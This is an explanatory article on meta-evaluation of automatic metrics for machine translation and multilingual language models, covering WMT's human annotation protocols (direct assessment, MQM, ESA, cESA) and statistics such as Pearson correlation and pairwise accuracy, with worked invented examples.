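# Meta-evaluation of evaluation metrics: the data it needs and why multilingual language-model evaluation lacks them

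## What meta-evaluation is and the three kinds of data it needs

Meta-evaluation is the evaluation of an evaluation method. In research on machine translation and language models, that method is usually an automatic metric, a procedure that scores generated text. To test the metric, researchers ask people to judge the same texts and measure how closely the metric's scores agree with the human ones. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) similarly defines meta-evaluation for translation as agreement or correlation calculated over many translations.

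Metrics exist because human judgment is slow and expensive. A developer who has changed a translation system can use a metric to score thousands of its outputs before deciding whether to keep the change. But the score alone doesn't show whether it tracks translation quality or something else, such as length, fluency regardless of meaning, or closeness to one translator's choice of words. Checking this requires comparing the scores with something outside the metric.

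A 2025 case from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, shows how wrong a metric can be. WMT runs shared tasks, competitions in which all teams work on the same test data. In the general translation task, teams enter translation systems and the organisers have people judge the translations. In a companion task, teams enter metrics, which the organisers test against those human judgments. WMT then publishes the source texts, translations, references and judgments.

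A combination of automatic metrics ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for translation from English into Egyptian Arabic, but human annotators gave its translations an average of 3.2 out of 100. They gave GPT-4.1, which was well behind it in the automatic ranking, an average of 77.0. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, suspect that some of Shy-hunyuan-MT's inflated automatic rankings arose because its developers had used metrics as the training signal, which rewards translations that metrics score highly. They also observe that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety the task called for, a mistake that a metric would probably miss if it took no account of the target language. When the organisers released the automatic ranking in August, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary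 Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that it might favour systems that re-rank their own candidate translations, for instance by quality estimation, and said that the human ranking would replace it.

### The terms and a small example

A system is the translation program or language model being evaluated. It takes an input, such as a paragraph to translate or a question to answer, and produces an output. A segment is the unit of output that is scored. In translation it is a sentence or paragraph, and in an open-ended task such as chat it is a whole response. Many metrics need a reference, a trusted translation or answer to compare the output with. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with its reference. Other metrics score a translation against the source text alone, which translation researchers call quality estimation. Metrics also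 include LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to grade outputs or to choose between two of them.

A human judgment is the score or preference a person gives an output under a set protocol, such as giving one overall score or marking every error. The meta-metric is the statistic that summarizes in one number how a metric's scores compare with human scores.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, write the arrangement down formally. Let Xᵢⱼ be the output of system i on input j, Yᵢⱼ the human score of that output, and F(Xᵢⱼ) the score that metric F gives it. A meta-metric C takes the whole collection of pairs and returns a number:

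C( { ( Yᵢⱼ , F(Xᵢⱼ) ) } )

A higher value of C means a better metric, by whatever standard C measures. The human score and the metric score in each pair have the same two subscripts because they are for the same system on the same input. In practice, people judge only some of the inputs because their time costs money, while the metric scores all of them, so C uses only the inputs that have both scores.

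The numbers below are invented. Three systems, A, B and C, each answered the same four inputs. People scored the answers from 0 to 100, and a metric scored them from 0 to 1.

| System | Scores from | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | People | 90 | 70 | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| A | Metric | .80 | .70 | .70 | .60 | .70 |
| B | People | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
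| B | Metric | .90 | .80 | .70 | .60 | .75 |
| C | People | 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| C | Metric | .60 | .50 | .60 | .30 | .50 |

People gave A a higher average score than B, 75 to 70, but the metric's average was higher for B, .75 to .70. C had the lowest average on both. The difference in scale doesn't matter here because only the order of the systems is being compared. A developer who had only the metric would have released B.

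System-level meta-evaluation uses averages like these to test whether the metric identifies the better system. Segment-level meta-evaluation uses the individual scores in the table to test whether the metric identifies the better of two outputs for the same input.

### Outputs, judgments and scores of the same items

The 24 scores in the table describe twelve outputs, and a real study has to keep the texts of those outputs as well as the scores. In *Déjà Vu*, Kreutzer, Briakou and colleagues (2025) state that meta-evaluation needs system outputs, human judgments of those outputs, and automatic evaluations of the same outputs. The paper compares the evaluation of multilingual language models with that of machine translation. It argues that translation researchers met similar problems earlier and spent decades developing ways to handle them, and that developers of language models could adopt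 many of those practices. The paper takes the perspective of translation research (Tom Kocmi, a co-author, is also the lead author of the WMT findings), but the requirement follows from the definition of meta-evaluation, and it is easy to check by removing each kind of data in turn.

If the developers of A, B and C had published their averages and deleted the texts, nobody could run a better metric on the old outputs a year later or ask more careful annotators to judge them again. WMT avoids this by publishing the texts. In 2023, Deutsch and colleagues used human ratings that WMT had collected the year before, for three language pairs with 13 to 15 systems each, to test GEMBA, a set of newly proposed metrics that prompt GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for quality scores. Kreutzer and colleagues credit the release of outputs with making possible both such retroactive comparisons and studies that follow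 metrics over many years.

Without human judgments, researchers can compare metrics only with one another. Agreement among metrics proves little, because several may share the same flaw, as the Egyptian Arabic case suggests. When metrics disagree, their scores alone cannot show which are wrong. Kocmi and colleagues ranked the competing translations of each paragraph by several metrics and found that in 24% of cases, two metrics placed the same translation at least 60% of the ranking apart, so at least one of the two must be badly wrong.

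For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the two languages in the 2025 test with the least available data, the organisers considered the reliability of their main metrics "unestablished", so they used chrF++ instead, a formula that measures the overlap of characters and words with a reference.

Researchers have looked for substitutes for human judgments. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) tests synthetic data in which texts are damaged to known degrees, so a good metric should give the more damaged versions lower scores. It reports that this method ranks metrics much as human judgments do on data in Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, with correlations above 0.9 in several configurations. The results for summarization and translation vary more. One of the high correlations, for translation from Czech into Ukrainian, is partly due to the default version of the overlap metric ROUGE, which discards Cyrillic letters and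 so fails on Ukrainian text. Even a crude test can identify it as the worst metric in the group. The paper could establish all this only by comparing its synthetic rankings with rankings from human judgments, so checking the method on a new language or task would still require human judgments.

WMT itself uses stand-ins for human scores, but only so that teams can check that their files are valid and their metrics performed reasonably. In 2026, teams had to submit metric scores by 2 August, while the organisers expected the human judgments around September. In the meantime, WMT (2026) showed teams a provisional leaderboard calculated from automatically derived scores, which it warned "do not reflect the true outcome".

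If only the automatic scores are missing, the data amount to an ordinary human evaluation, which may rank the systems very well but doesn't test any metric. This gap is the easiest to fill, since anyone who has the outputs can run a metric on them. Finding metrics worth running is harder. As Kreutzer and colleagues point out, chat and other open-ended tasks don't have decades of metric research behind them, and developers mostly rely on LLM judges.

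A study with all the necessary data still fails if the data cover different items. System A's human score of 90 on input 1 and its metric score of .60 on input 4 concern two different texts, so comparing them provides no evidence about the metric. Averaging the scores does not solve the problem, because inputs differ in difficulty. In the 2025 translations from English into Estonian, the best system's human average was 96.8 on literary text and 71.0 on transcribed speech. If people had judged only the literary text and a metric had scored only the speech, a mismatch between their scores could have come from the metric or from the difference in texts.

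WMT's procedures guard against this. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators worked on the half of the inputs whose translations differed most between systems. For each input, either every selected system's translation received two annotations or none received any. The 2026 task files label every translation by item and system, and a team that enters a language pair must score every translation in that pair.

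The data requirement also holds for a different kind of meta-metric. Gao and colleagues doubt that metrics should aim to agree with people. They propose using a metric alongside human judgments to reduce how many judgments a study needs, and their Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio measures that reduction. A ratio of 0.4 means that a comparison of systems reaches the same statistical conclusion with about 40% fewer human-annotated segments. Even a metric whose scores fall when human scores rise can be useful by this standard, because its scores still help predict the human ones. Researchers still need human and metric scores for the same outputs to calculate the ratio.

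### Related checks that answer other questions

The invented table has two uses that people easily confuse. The human averages show which of systems A, B and C is best, while meta-evaluation compares the human scores with the metric scores to evaluate the metric. In the formal version, a comparison of systems holds the scoring method fixed and varies i, while a comparison of metrics holds the outputs and human scores fixed and varies F.

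Checking a benchmark for wrong answers is also different from meta-evaluation. If the answer key to a mathematics test contains an error, a model that solves the problem correctly loses the point. Kreutzer and colleagues list this label noise among the problems that carry over from evaluation in a single language to multilingual evaluation. The key can be corrected without anyone judging a system's outputs. The two problems overlap in translation, where a poor reference translation can make a sound metric look bad. Human references are often not among the best translations. In the 2025 human ranking, they reached the top group for only six of the 15 language pairs that had them.

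WMT measures agreement among annotators by giving all the annotators for a language the same set of translations and correlating their scores with each other, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For Egyptian Arabic the correlation was 0.96, so careless or inconsistent annotators can hardly explain why the automatic ranking failed there. For Maasai it was 0.17, and the annotators gave the human translations, which chrF++ used as references, an average of 9.6 out of 100. If chrF++ and the annotators disagree about a Maasai translation, we cannot tell from the scores whether the formula, the references or the annotators are at fault.

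A metric can therefore be tested clearly only if people agree closely with one another, and their level of agreement also serves as a benchmark for the metric. Lavie and colleagues point out that with two human scores for every translation, researchers can treat one set as if it came from a metric and see how well it predicts the other.

### Why multilingual language models are the harder case

Translation researchers have tested metrics this way every year at WMT since Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues started in 2007. The yearly comparison with human judgments has been important because it showed that metrics good enough for the statistical translation systems of that period no longer worked for the neural systems that replaced them.

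People use multilingual language models to chat, summarise and answer questions in dozens of languages, as well as to translate. A metric that works in English may fail in another language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of work outside English, recommends comparing the validity of LLM judges across the target languages. For languages with little data, it calls for human evaluation of at least a small subset.

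In a large meta-evaluation, *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, Jangra and de Wynter (2026) collected human ratings in ten languages on four dimensions of quality and tested 32 metrics against them. Their data cover one task, writing in a personalised style. They also warn that the usual correlations with human scores can be unstable across languages or datasets.

Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the slow start partly to the two research communities working apart and the models changing very fast. But translation evaluation kept up even though translation systems also changed fast. So they check which of the outputs, judgments and automatic scores are missing, to find out why multilingual evaluation has not made similar progress.

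## How people judge translations

A flaw in the human scores distorts the evaluation of every metric tested against them. The annotation protocol, which defines what annotators look at and record, is therefore important. WMT has replaced its protocol several times since 2006, looking for judgments that were more consistent or cheaper to collect.

### From five-point scales to ranking

In the first WMT evaluation, in 2006, annotators gave each translation two scores from 1 to 5, one for adequacy (how much of the original meaning it kept) and one for fluency (how well it read). Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, trace this distinction to the ALPAC report, a 1966 review of machine translation that used the terms "fidelity" and "intelligibility".

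Annotators using the two scales weren't told how to measure an amount of meaning, or how many grammatical mistakes separated a 3 from a 4. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) noticed in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* that many people made up their own rules or used the scales only to rank competing translations. People's adequacy and fluency scores were also so closely correlated that the distinction between them might be false.

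The WMT organisers compared three kinds of judgment on the 2007 entries, which were translations between English and French, German, Spanish or Czech. Annotators scored adequacy and fluency, ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, and ranked translations of a single highlighted phrase within a sentence. More than 100 people, including members of the competing teams, spent 330 hours on the work and made over 81,000 judgments. To check the annotators' consistency, the organisers showed each of them 10% of the items twice and drew 40% of the items from a pool that all annotators shared.

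Callison-Burch and colleagues measured agreement with the kappa coefficient, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E))

Here P(A) is the share of cases in which two judgments agreed and P(E) is the share expected by chance. A person comparing two translations can prefer one, prefer the other or call a tie, so P(E) is 1/3 for ranking. Annotators agreed on 58.2% of the comparisons between whole sentences, which gives (0.582 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.373, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

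| Kind of judgment | Agreement between two people | κ between two people | κ for one person judging twice | Average time per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency, 1–5 | 40.0% | 0.250 | 0.537 | 26 seconds for both scales |
| Adequacy, 1–5 | 38.0% | 0.226 | 0.468 | (as above) |
| Ranking sentences | 58.2% | 0.373 | 0.623 | 20 seconds |
| Ranking phrases | 69.3% | 0.540 | 0.738 | 11 seconds |

Ranking was faster and more consistent. Ranking is an easier task, but that explains only part of the gain. When the organisers converted the adequacy and fluency scores into rankings, κ rose only to 0.307 and 0.281, compared with 0.373 for sentence ranking. The paper calls 0.373 "moderate" agreement, although it counts only as "fair" on the scale the paper cites. Agreement was highest for phrase ranking, but a judgment of one phrase leaves out errors in the rest of the sentence.

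The organisers then used the judgments to test eleven metrics. For translation into English, three metrics agreed with people better than BLEU did, though nobody checked whether the differences could be due to chance. A metric that compares semantic roles (roughly, who did what to whom) correlated best with adequacy, fluency and sentence ranking, while ParaEval-recall, which gives credit for paraphrases of the reference, correlated best with phrase ranking. For translation out of English, BLEU's correlation was 0.657 with adequacy but only 0.352 with sentence ranking.

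Human and automatic evaluations also ranked the systems differently. Entries from the translation company SYSTRAN ranked first 32% of the time in the human evaluation but 2% of the time in the automatic one.

### From ranking to direct assessment

Ranking became WMT's official method in 2008. A ranking shows which translation is better, but not whether either is good. A system's rank also depends on which other systems it is compared with, so a decent system loses most of its comparisons if annotators happen to see it mainly next to excellent ones. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues point out in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) that researchers often correct for this with a statistical model, whose results are harder to interpret than a plain average.

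Direct assessment avoids the problem by asking annotators to score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. It became WMT's official method in 2017. Freitag and colleagues attribute the change to earlier findings that annotators were more consistent on a 100-point scale than on a five-point one, and that fluency followed adequacy so closely that WMT could concentrate on adequacy.

Some annotators are stricter than others, so WMT also standardised the scores. It subtracted each annotator's average from their scores and divided the results by their standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores spread. Suppose a strict annotator averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and a generous one averages 80 with a standard deviation of 10. A 70 from the strict annotator and a 90 from the generous one both become 1.

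One quick score per translation is cheap to collect and doesn't seem to require an expert. For translation into English, WMT used crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks). They compared each output with a reference translation, so they didn't need to know the source language. For translation out of English, researchers and translators compared the output with the source. This worked while systems made obvious mistakes, but as translations improved, the remaining errors became harder to see, and crowd workers tend to forgive subtle errors more than professional translators do.

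### MQM: counting errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, came out of two European research projects that ran from 2012 to 2018. Annotators don't choose a score. They highlight each error and label it with a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may mislead the reader, while a minor one is noticeable but does not change the meaning. A formula then turns the errors into a score:

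MQM score = −(5 × major errors + 1 × minor errors + 0.1 × minor punctuation errors)

A segment with no errors scores 0, and one too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors scores −25, the same as five major errors. Freitag and colleagues wrote these penalties as positive numbers, but WMT now uses negative ones so that a higher score is better.

The MQM standard suggests a weight of 10 for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and chose 5, which gave the best balance between ranking systems stably and being able to tell them apart.

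In an invented example, a system translates the German sentence "Die Sitzung wurde auf Donnerstag verschoben, weil der Direktor krank ist." as "The meeting was postponed to Tuesday because the director are ill", without a full stop. "Donnerstag" means Thursday, so "Tuesday" is a mistranslation. This is a major error, for which the translation loses 5 points. It loses 1 point for "are", a minor grammatical error, and 0.1 for the missing full stop, so its score is −6.1.

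### How the new ratings changed the results

To find out whether this extra work mattered, Freitag and colleagues had professional translators use MQM to re-rate entries from the 2020 WMT competition. They used 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each segment had ten translations, two or three of them by humans. Three translators rated every segment and could see the whole document. For comparison, crowd workers and a separate group of professionals gave the same translations a plain score from 0 to 6.

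The table gives the rank of each English–German translation under the four sets of ratings, with the MQM scores written as negative numbers.

| Translation | Official WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM | MQM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Human-A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.91 |
| Human-P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | −1.41 |
| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | −2.02 |
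| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 | −2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 | −2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | −2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | −2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −2.99 |

Human-P, an existing human translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could, changed rank the most. It came last in the official ratings, but the professionals preferred it to every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters favour literal translations because such translations are easier to check. For Chinese into English, only one of the two human translations was included in the official ratings, where it came last of nine, but both ranked above all the machine translations under MQM.

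Crowd workers do not explain all of these problems, because the official English–German ratings came from researchers and translators. In that language pair, crowd ratings on the 0–6 scale came closer to the MQM ranking than the official ratings did. Crowd workers did worse on Chinese into English, where they ranked one human translation seventh. The official ratings also had gaps. After quality control, they averaged fewer than one rating per segment, and they covered different documents for different systems.

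The professionals who gave plain 0–6 scores ranked the systems in almost the same order as the MQM raters in both language pairs, so MQM's detail alone does not explain why the ranking changed. This agreement between two separate groups using different methods is good evidence that the new ranking is the better one. On single segments, however, the two groups' scores had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, so the choice of protocol matters much more for judging segments than for ranking systems.

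The metrics also looked better when judged against the new ratings. Freitag and colleagues took the metrics entered at WMT in 2020 and compared their rankings of the machine systems with both the official human ranking and the MQM one. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the metrics' average correlation was higher with MQM, rising from 0.436 to 0.637 for English into German and from 0.309 to 0.443 for Chinese into English. Almost every metric agreed with MQM more closely than the official human ratings did.

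The order of the metrics also changed. For Chinese into English, five simple metrics that compare surface wording, including BLEU, had an average correlation of 0.514 with the official ratings, well above the average for all metrics. Their average correlation with MQM was 0.343, below the average for all metrics. A researcher who trusted the official ratings would have kept the simple metrics and passed over better ones. These figures come from only eight machine systems, so chance could account for some of the difference.

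The MQM ratings also showed that the metrics failed to score human translations as better than machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added human translations to the English–German systems, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell from 0.637 to 0.123. Their average correlation with the official ratings fell only from 0.436 to 0.387, so most of the problem was not visible there, because those ratings had put Human-P last.

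### ESA: errors first, then a score

MQM needs trained annotators and many ratings. Freitag and colleagues estimated that getting a ranking close to the one from their full data would take 951 ratings per system for English into German and 3,720 for Chinese into English. Error Span Annotation (ESA), which Kocmi and others introduced in 2024, is a compromise between MQM and direct assessment. Annotators mark errors as minor or major but don't classify them by type, then score the segment from 0 to 100.

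An ESA annotator would mark the same three errors in the sentence about the postponed meeting, then score the sentence as a whole. The guidelines describe a score of 33 as flawed, with substantial issues, and 66 as good, with small ones. The wrong day is a serious mistake in an otherwise clear sentence, so one annotator might give it 45 and another 60. Under MQM, both would arrive at −6.1 because the marked errors determine the score. But MQM deducts 5 points for any major error, whether it sends people to a meeting on the wrong day or garbles a passing remark, while ESA lets the annotator decide how much the error matters.

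Kocmi and colleagues expect ESA scores to be more robust than direct assessment scores because annotators choose a score right after marking the errors. At WMT 2025, they used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs with human evaluation, and MQM for English into Korean and Japanese into Chinese.

They used the character-based formula chrF to measure how much the translations of each input overlapped, and selected the half of the inputs on which systems differed most. If every system translates a paragraph in nearly the same way, their scores will be nearly the same too, so annotating it reveals little about which system is better. However, because people judge only that half, the average scores don't describe the rest of the test.

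### Double annotation and agreement

The 14 ESA language pairs had two judgments per translation, while the MQM pairs had one. Averaging two scores reduces the effect of one annotator's mistakes, and it halves the variance of the error if the two annotators' errors are unrelated and equally large. Having two scores also makes it possible to measure how much annotators disagree.

Earlier WMT evaluations used quality checks to exclude unreliable annotators. Kocmi and colleagues dropped these checks in 2025 because they took up annotation time and were not very reliable themselves. Instead, each annotator spent about an hour on a control task, judging the same set of translations as the others. Kocmi and colleagues used these judgments to calculate agreement and to estimate which annotators were strict and which were inconsistent.

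Agreement between annotators varied widely, even among languages other than the two extremes, Egyptian Arabic and Maasai. For translations from English, the correlation between annotators was 0.85 for Bhojpuri, 0.69 for Icelandic, 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. Neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed. Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator each for English into Czech and Czech into German, and give no agreement figure for either.

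A low correlation between annotators doesn't necessarily mean they were careless. People agree more easily when some translations are excellent and others terrible. The systems' average scores for Bhojpuri ran from 1.7 to 94.9, while those for Chinese ran only from 70.5 to 88.4, so the Chinese annotators had finer distinctions to make. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the range for English into Ukrainian was narrower still, and its two annotators reached a correlation of 0.64. Japanese and Chinese had about 40 annotators each, so their scoring habits could differ more.

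Correlation also doesn't show whether one annotator is harsher than another. If one gives every translation 20 points less than the other, their correlation is still 1. This difference doesn't affect the ranking of systems when both annotators judge the same translations from every system, but it can distort the ranking when they judge different ones.

### cESA: several translations at once

For 2026, WMT moved to contrastive ESA, or cESA. Annotators still mark errors and score each translation, but they now see three translations of the same document side by side. This restores an advantage of the 2007 ranking screens, which let people compare up to five translations, while keeping scores that can be interpreted on their own.

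The protocol also gives annotators firmer guidance. Scores go up in steps of 5, and the guidelines describe five ranges. A score from 45 to 60, for example, means the translation conveys the main ideas but has noticeable inaccuracies and needs substantial revision. Annotators work through an interactive tutorial before they start, and they can change earlier scores.

Zouhar and colleagues tested the changes on English-to-Japanese translations from WMT 2025. They first compared ESA with a version of cESA that showed one translation at a time, so only the guidance and the interface differed. The average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation fell from 15.9 points to 13.4, but the time per segment rose from 151 seconds to 167.

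In a larger trial with different annotators, the number of translations on the screen varied. With three instead of one, the time per segment fell 31%, from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the gap between different annotators' scores fell from 20.0 points to 17.0. Individual annotators did not become more consistent. When they scored the same translation twice, the gap between their scores was 10.5 points with three translations on the screen and 9.7 with one. Showing four translations was slower than showing three.

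The 31% time saving is relative to one-at-a-time cESA. Zouhar and colleagues did not time the three-translation version against ordinary ESA, but if the slowdown from the first trial carried over to the second, the saving over ESA would be about 24%. The evidence also comes from a single language pair.

When people see several translations together, the score they give one could depend on the others. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored about half a point lower on average when a stronger one was on the screen. This effect is small compared with most differences between systems, and choosing the combinations at random spreads it across systems.

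WMT also changed which systems people judge. In 2025, automatic metrics narrowed the field to about 18 systems per language pair before human evaluation began, so a metric's mistake could exclude a good system. The plan for 2026 was to have people judge every system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). To make this affordable, annotators would see weaker systems less often as the evaluation went on. The plan removes most of the dependence on metrics but leaves fewer human scores for testing metrics on poor translations.

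### Losing Korean and Japanese

Even with cheaper protocols, someone has to find and pay the annotators. WMT relies on partners for this, including Microsoft, Google, Cohere and several universities and language institutes. On 23 July 2026, the day it released the files for the metric test, WMT (2026) removed English–Korean because it could not obtain human evaluations and English–Japanese because it might not be able to, leaving 21 language pairs.

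Both languages have plenty of translation systems and speakers. A year earlier, WMT had published human scores for 18 systems in each of the two pairs, and 40 people had worked on the Japanese translations alone. English into Japanese was also the pair on which Zouhar and colleagues had tested cESA.

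## Testing a metric on whole systems

To test a metric on whole systems, researchers average each system's human scores and its metric scores, then compare the two sets of averages. WMT has changed the statistic it uses for this comparison several times, and some of these changes fixed one problem but brought back an older one. Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, trace the changes from Spearman's rank correlation (2007 to 2013) to Pearson correlation (2014 to 2020) and pairwise accuracy (2021 to 2023). In 2024, WMT replaced pairwise accuracy with their proposal, soft pairwise accuracy.

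### Pearson correlation and outliers

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. If hᵢ is the average human score of system i, mᵢ is its average metric score, and h̄ and m̄ are the means over all systems, the correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √( Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² )

It is 1 if the points lie on a rising line and −1 if they lie on a falling line. For the invented systems A, B and C, the mean of the human averages is 65 and the mean of the metric averages is 0.65.

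| System | Human average minus 65 | Metric average minus .65 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | .05 | 0.50 |
| B | 5 | .10 | 0.50 |
| C | −15 | −.15 | 2.25 |

The products add up to 3.25, and the bottom of the fraction is √(350 × 0.035) = 3.5, so r = 0.93. The correlation is high even though the metric would lead a developer to release B instead of A. Most of the 3.25 comes from C, which is so weak that its low quality is easy to detect. Without C, the correlation is −1. If C were even worse, with an average of 20 from people and .20 from the metric, the correlation would rise to 0.99, although the metric would still rank A and B in the wrong order.

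Spearman's correlation is 0.5 here and would stay at 0.5 however bad C became, because it uses only the systems' ranks. WMT stopped using it because it penalises a metric as heavily for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping two very different ones.

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, checked how much outliers like C had affected the WMT results of 2019. They calculated a robust score for each system from its human average s:

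z = (s − median) / (1.483 × the median distance from the median)

They removed any system whose z was above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule uses medians because an extreme system distorts the mean and standard deviation. In the invented example, the median is 70 and the systems' distances from it are 5, 0 and 20, with a median of 5. C's z is −20 / 7.4 = −2.7, so the rule removes it. Mathur and colleagues looked for outliers only in the human scores, because a system that people rate as ordinary but a metric scores very inaccurately is evidence against the metric and should stay in.

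The table gives some of their correlations, first with all systems and then without the outliers. ESIM is a neural model trained to compare a translation with its reference, and YiSi-2 compares a translation with the source text.

| Language pair | Systems | BLEU | ESIM | YiSi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 22 → 20 | 0.97 → 0.81 | 0.99 → 0.93 | 0.92 → −0.01 |
| English–Kazakh | 11 → 9 | 0.85 → 0.58 | 0.98 → 0.90 | 0.34 → 0.69 |
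| English–Russian | 12 → 11 | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.99 → 0.99 | −0.77 → 0.13 |
| Gujarati–English | 11 → 10 | 0.83 → 0.97 | 0.88 → 0.99 | −0.57 → 0.82 |
| Lithuanian–English | 11 → 10 | 0.96 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.99 | 0.44 → 0.35 |

For English into German, BLEU seemed almost as good as ESIM until the two outliers were removed. YiSi-2's correlation of 0.92 came entirely from the outliers, and its scores for the other 20 systems did not correlate with the human scores. Outliers can also make a metric look worse. Most metrics scored one poor Gujarati–English system too highly, so removing it raised their correlations. But the metrics had still misjudged that system, and Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the correlation without outliers.

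Mathur and colleagues also showed that four systems are too few to tell whether metrics do worse on strong ones. The organisers of the 2019 test had worried that they do, because in seven of 18 language pairs the correlation fell as the comparison was restricted to the best systems, and it approached zero or turned negative when only four were left. Mathur and colleagues instead moved a window of four systems along the whole ranking and found that the correlation was unstable at every level of quality. For German into English, BLEU correlated perfectly with human judgements on the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1 on the top four, even though the two groups have three systems in common.

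### Pairwise accuracy

Developers mostly use a metric to choose between two systems, and pairwise accuracy tests it on that choice. It is the share of pairs of systems that the metric puts in the same order as people do:

PA = (number of pairs in the same order) / (number of pairs)

N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the three invented systems form three. The metric orders A and C correctly, and B and C, but not A and B, so its pairwise accuracy (PA) is 2/3, where guessing would average 1/2. Both correctly ordered pairs still include C, but making C worse wouldn't raise the accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation is the same statistic on a different scale, 2 × PA − 1, which is 1/3 here.

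*To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) applied pairwise accuracy to human judgments that Microsoft had collected from 2018 to 2021 while deciding which translation models to release. The collection has 2.3 million sentence-level judgments of 4,380 systems, covering 101 languages and 232 translation directions, whereas a WMT metrics test at the time used about 170 systems. Paid bilingual annotators rated the translations against the source text using direct assessment. Each comparison included two to four systems, all rated on the same set of about 500 sentences.

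Pearson correlation would have been misleading for this mix of languages, because some metrics' scores had a different range in each language pair. Pairwise accuracy uses only the direction of the difference between two systems' scores, so Kocmi and colleagues could pool system pairs across languages. They counted a pair of systems only if the same annotation campaign had covered both.

The next table shows the percentage of pairs that each metric ordered correctly. COMET and BLEURT are neural models trained on human scores, COMET-src is a version of COMET that doesn't use a reference, and chrF and BLEU measure overlap with a reference. The second and third columns include only pairs whose human scores differed by a statistically significant amount, at two levels of strictness.

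| Metric | All 3,344 pairs | 1,717 pairs with p < 0.05 | 1,176 pairs with p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 83.4 | 96.5 | 99.2 |
| COMET-src | 83.2 | 95.3 | 98.1 |
| BLEURT | 80.0 | 93.8 | 98.2 |
| chrF | 75.6 | 89.5 | 96.2 |
| BLEU | 74.6 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

Restricting the test to pairs of systems whose human scores differed significantly raised COMET's accuracy by 13 points and BLEU's by nearly 14. In almost half of the pairs, the human scores didn't clearly separate the two systems. The table implies that COMET agreed with the human order in about 70% of those unclear pairs and BLEU in about 60%. The human order in such a pair may be wrong, so a disagreement with it is weak evidence against the metric. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) points out that no metric should be expected to reach perfect accuracy against noisy human scores, and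 recommends publishing an estimate of the highest accuracy a metric could reach.

Including very easy pairs makes metrics look more alike. When Kocmi and colleagues looked only at the 541 pairs with human p-values between 0.05 and 0.001, leaving out both near-ties and obvious differences, COMET's accuracy was 90.6% and BLEU's was 74.3%, a gap twice as wide as in the full set. The top six metrics kept their order, but Prism-src, another metric that uses no reference, rose from eleventh to seventh, although the paper reports that the order of the metrics stayed the same.

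BLEU may even have looked better than it was, because Microsoft had used it to decide which new models to send to annotators. A good model with a poor BLEU score would never have reached them. In 161 comparisons between Microsoft's own older and newer models, BLEU had the highest accuracy, 99.4%. In 246 comparisons with other companies' systems, which BLEU had not preselected, its accuracy was 90.7% and COMET's was 98.4%. Kocmi and colleagues call this indirect evidence, since nobody had judged the rejected models.

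Although the collection is large, it is more informative about some languages than others. Most pairs involve English and languages with plenty of data, and including the metric Prism limited the comparison to 39 target languages. Microsoft published the human judgments and the metric scores but, for legal reasons, not the test sets or the translations. Outsiders can therefore check the calculations but can't run a new metric on the same translations.

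### Adding statistical confidence

Pairwise accuracy gives a metric full credit for ranking two systems in the correct order and none for the wrong order, even if the systems are practically equal. In such cases it rewards or penalises the metric almost at random, as Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, the report on WMT's 2024 metrics test.

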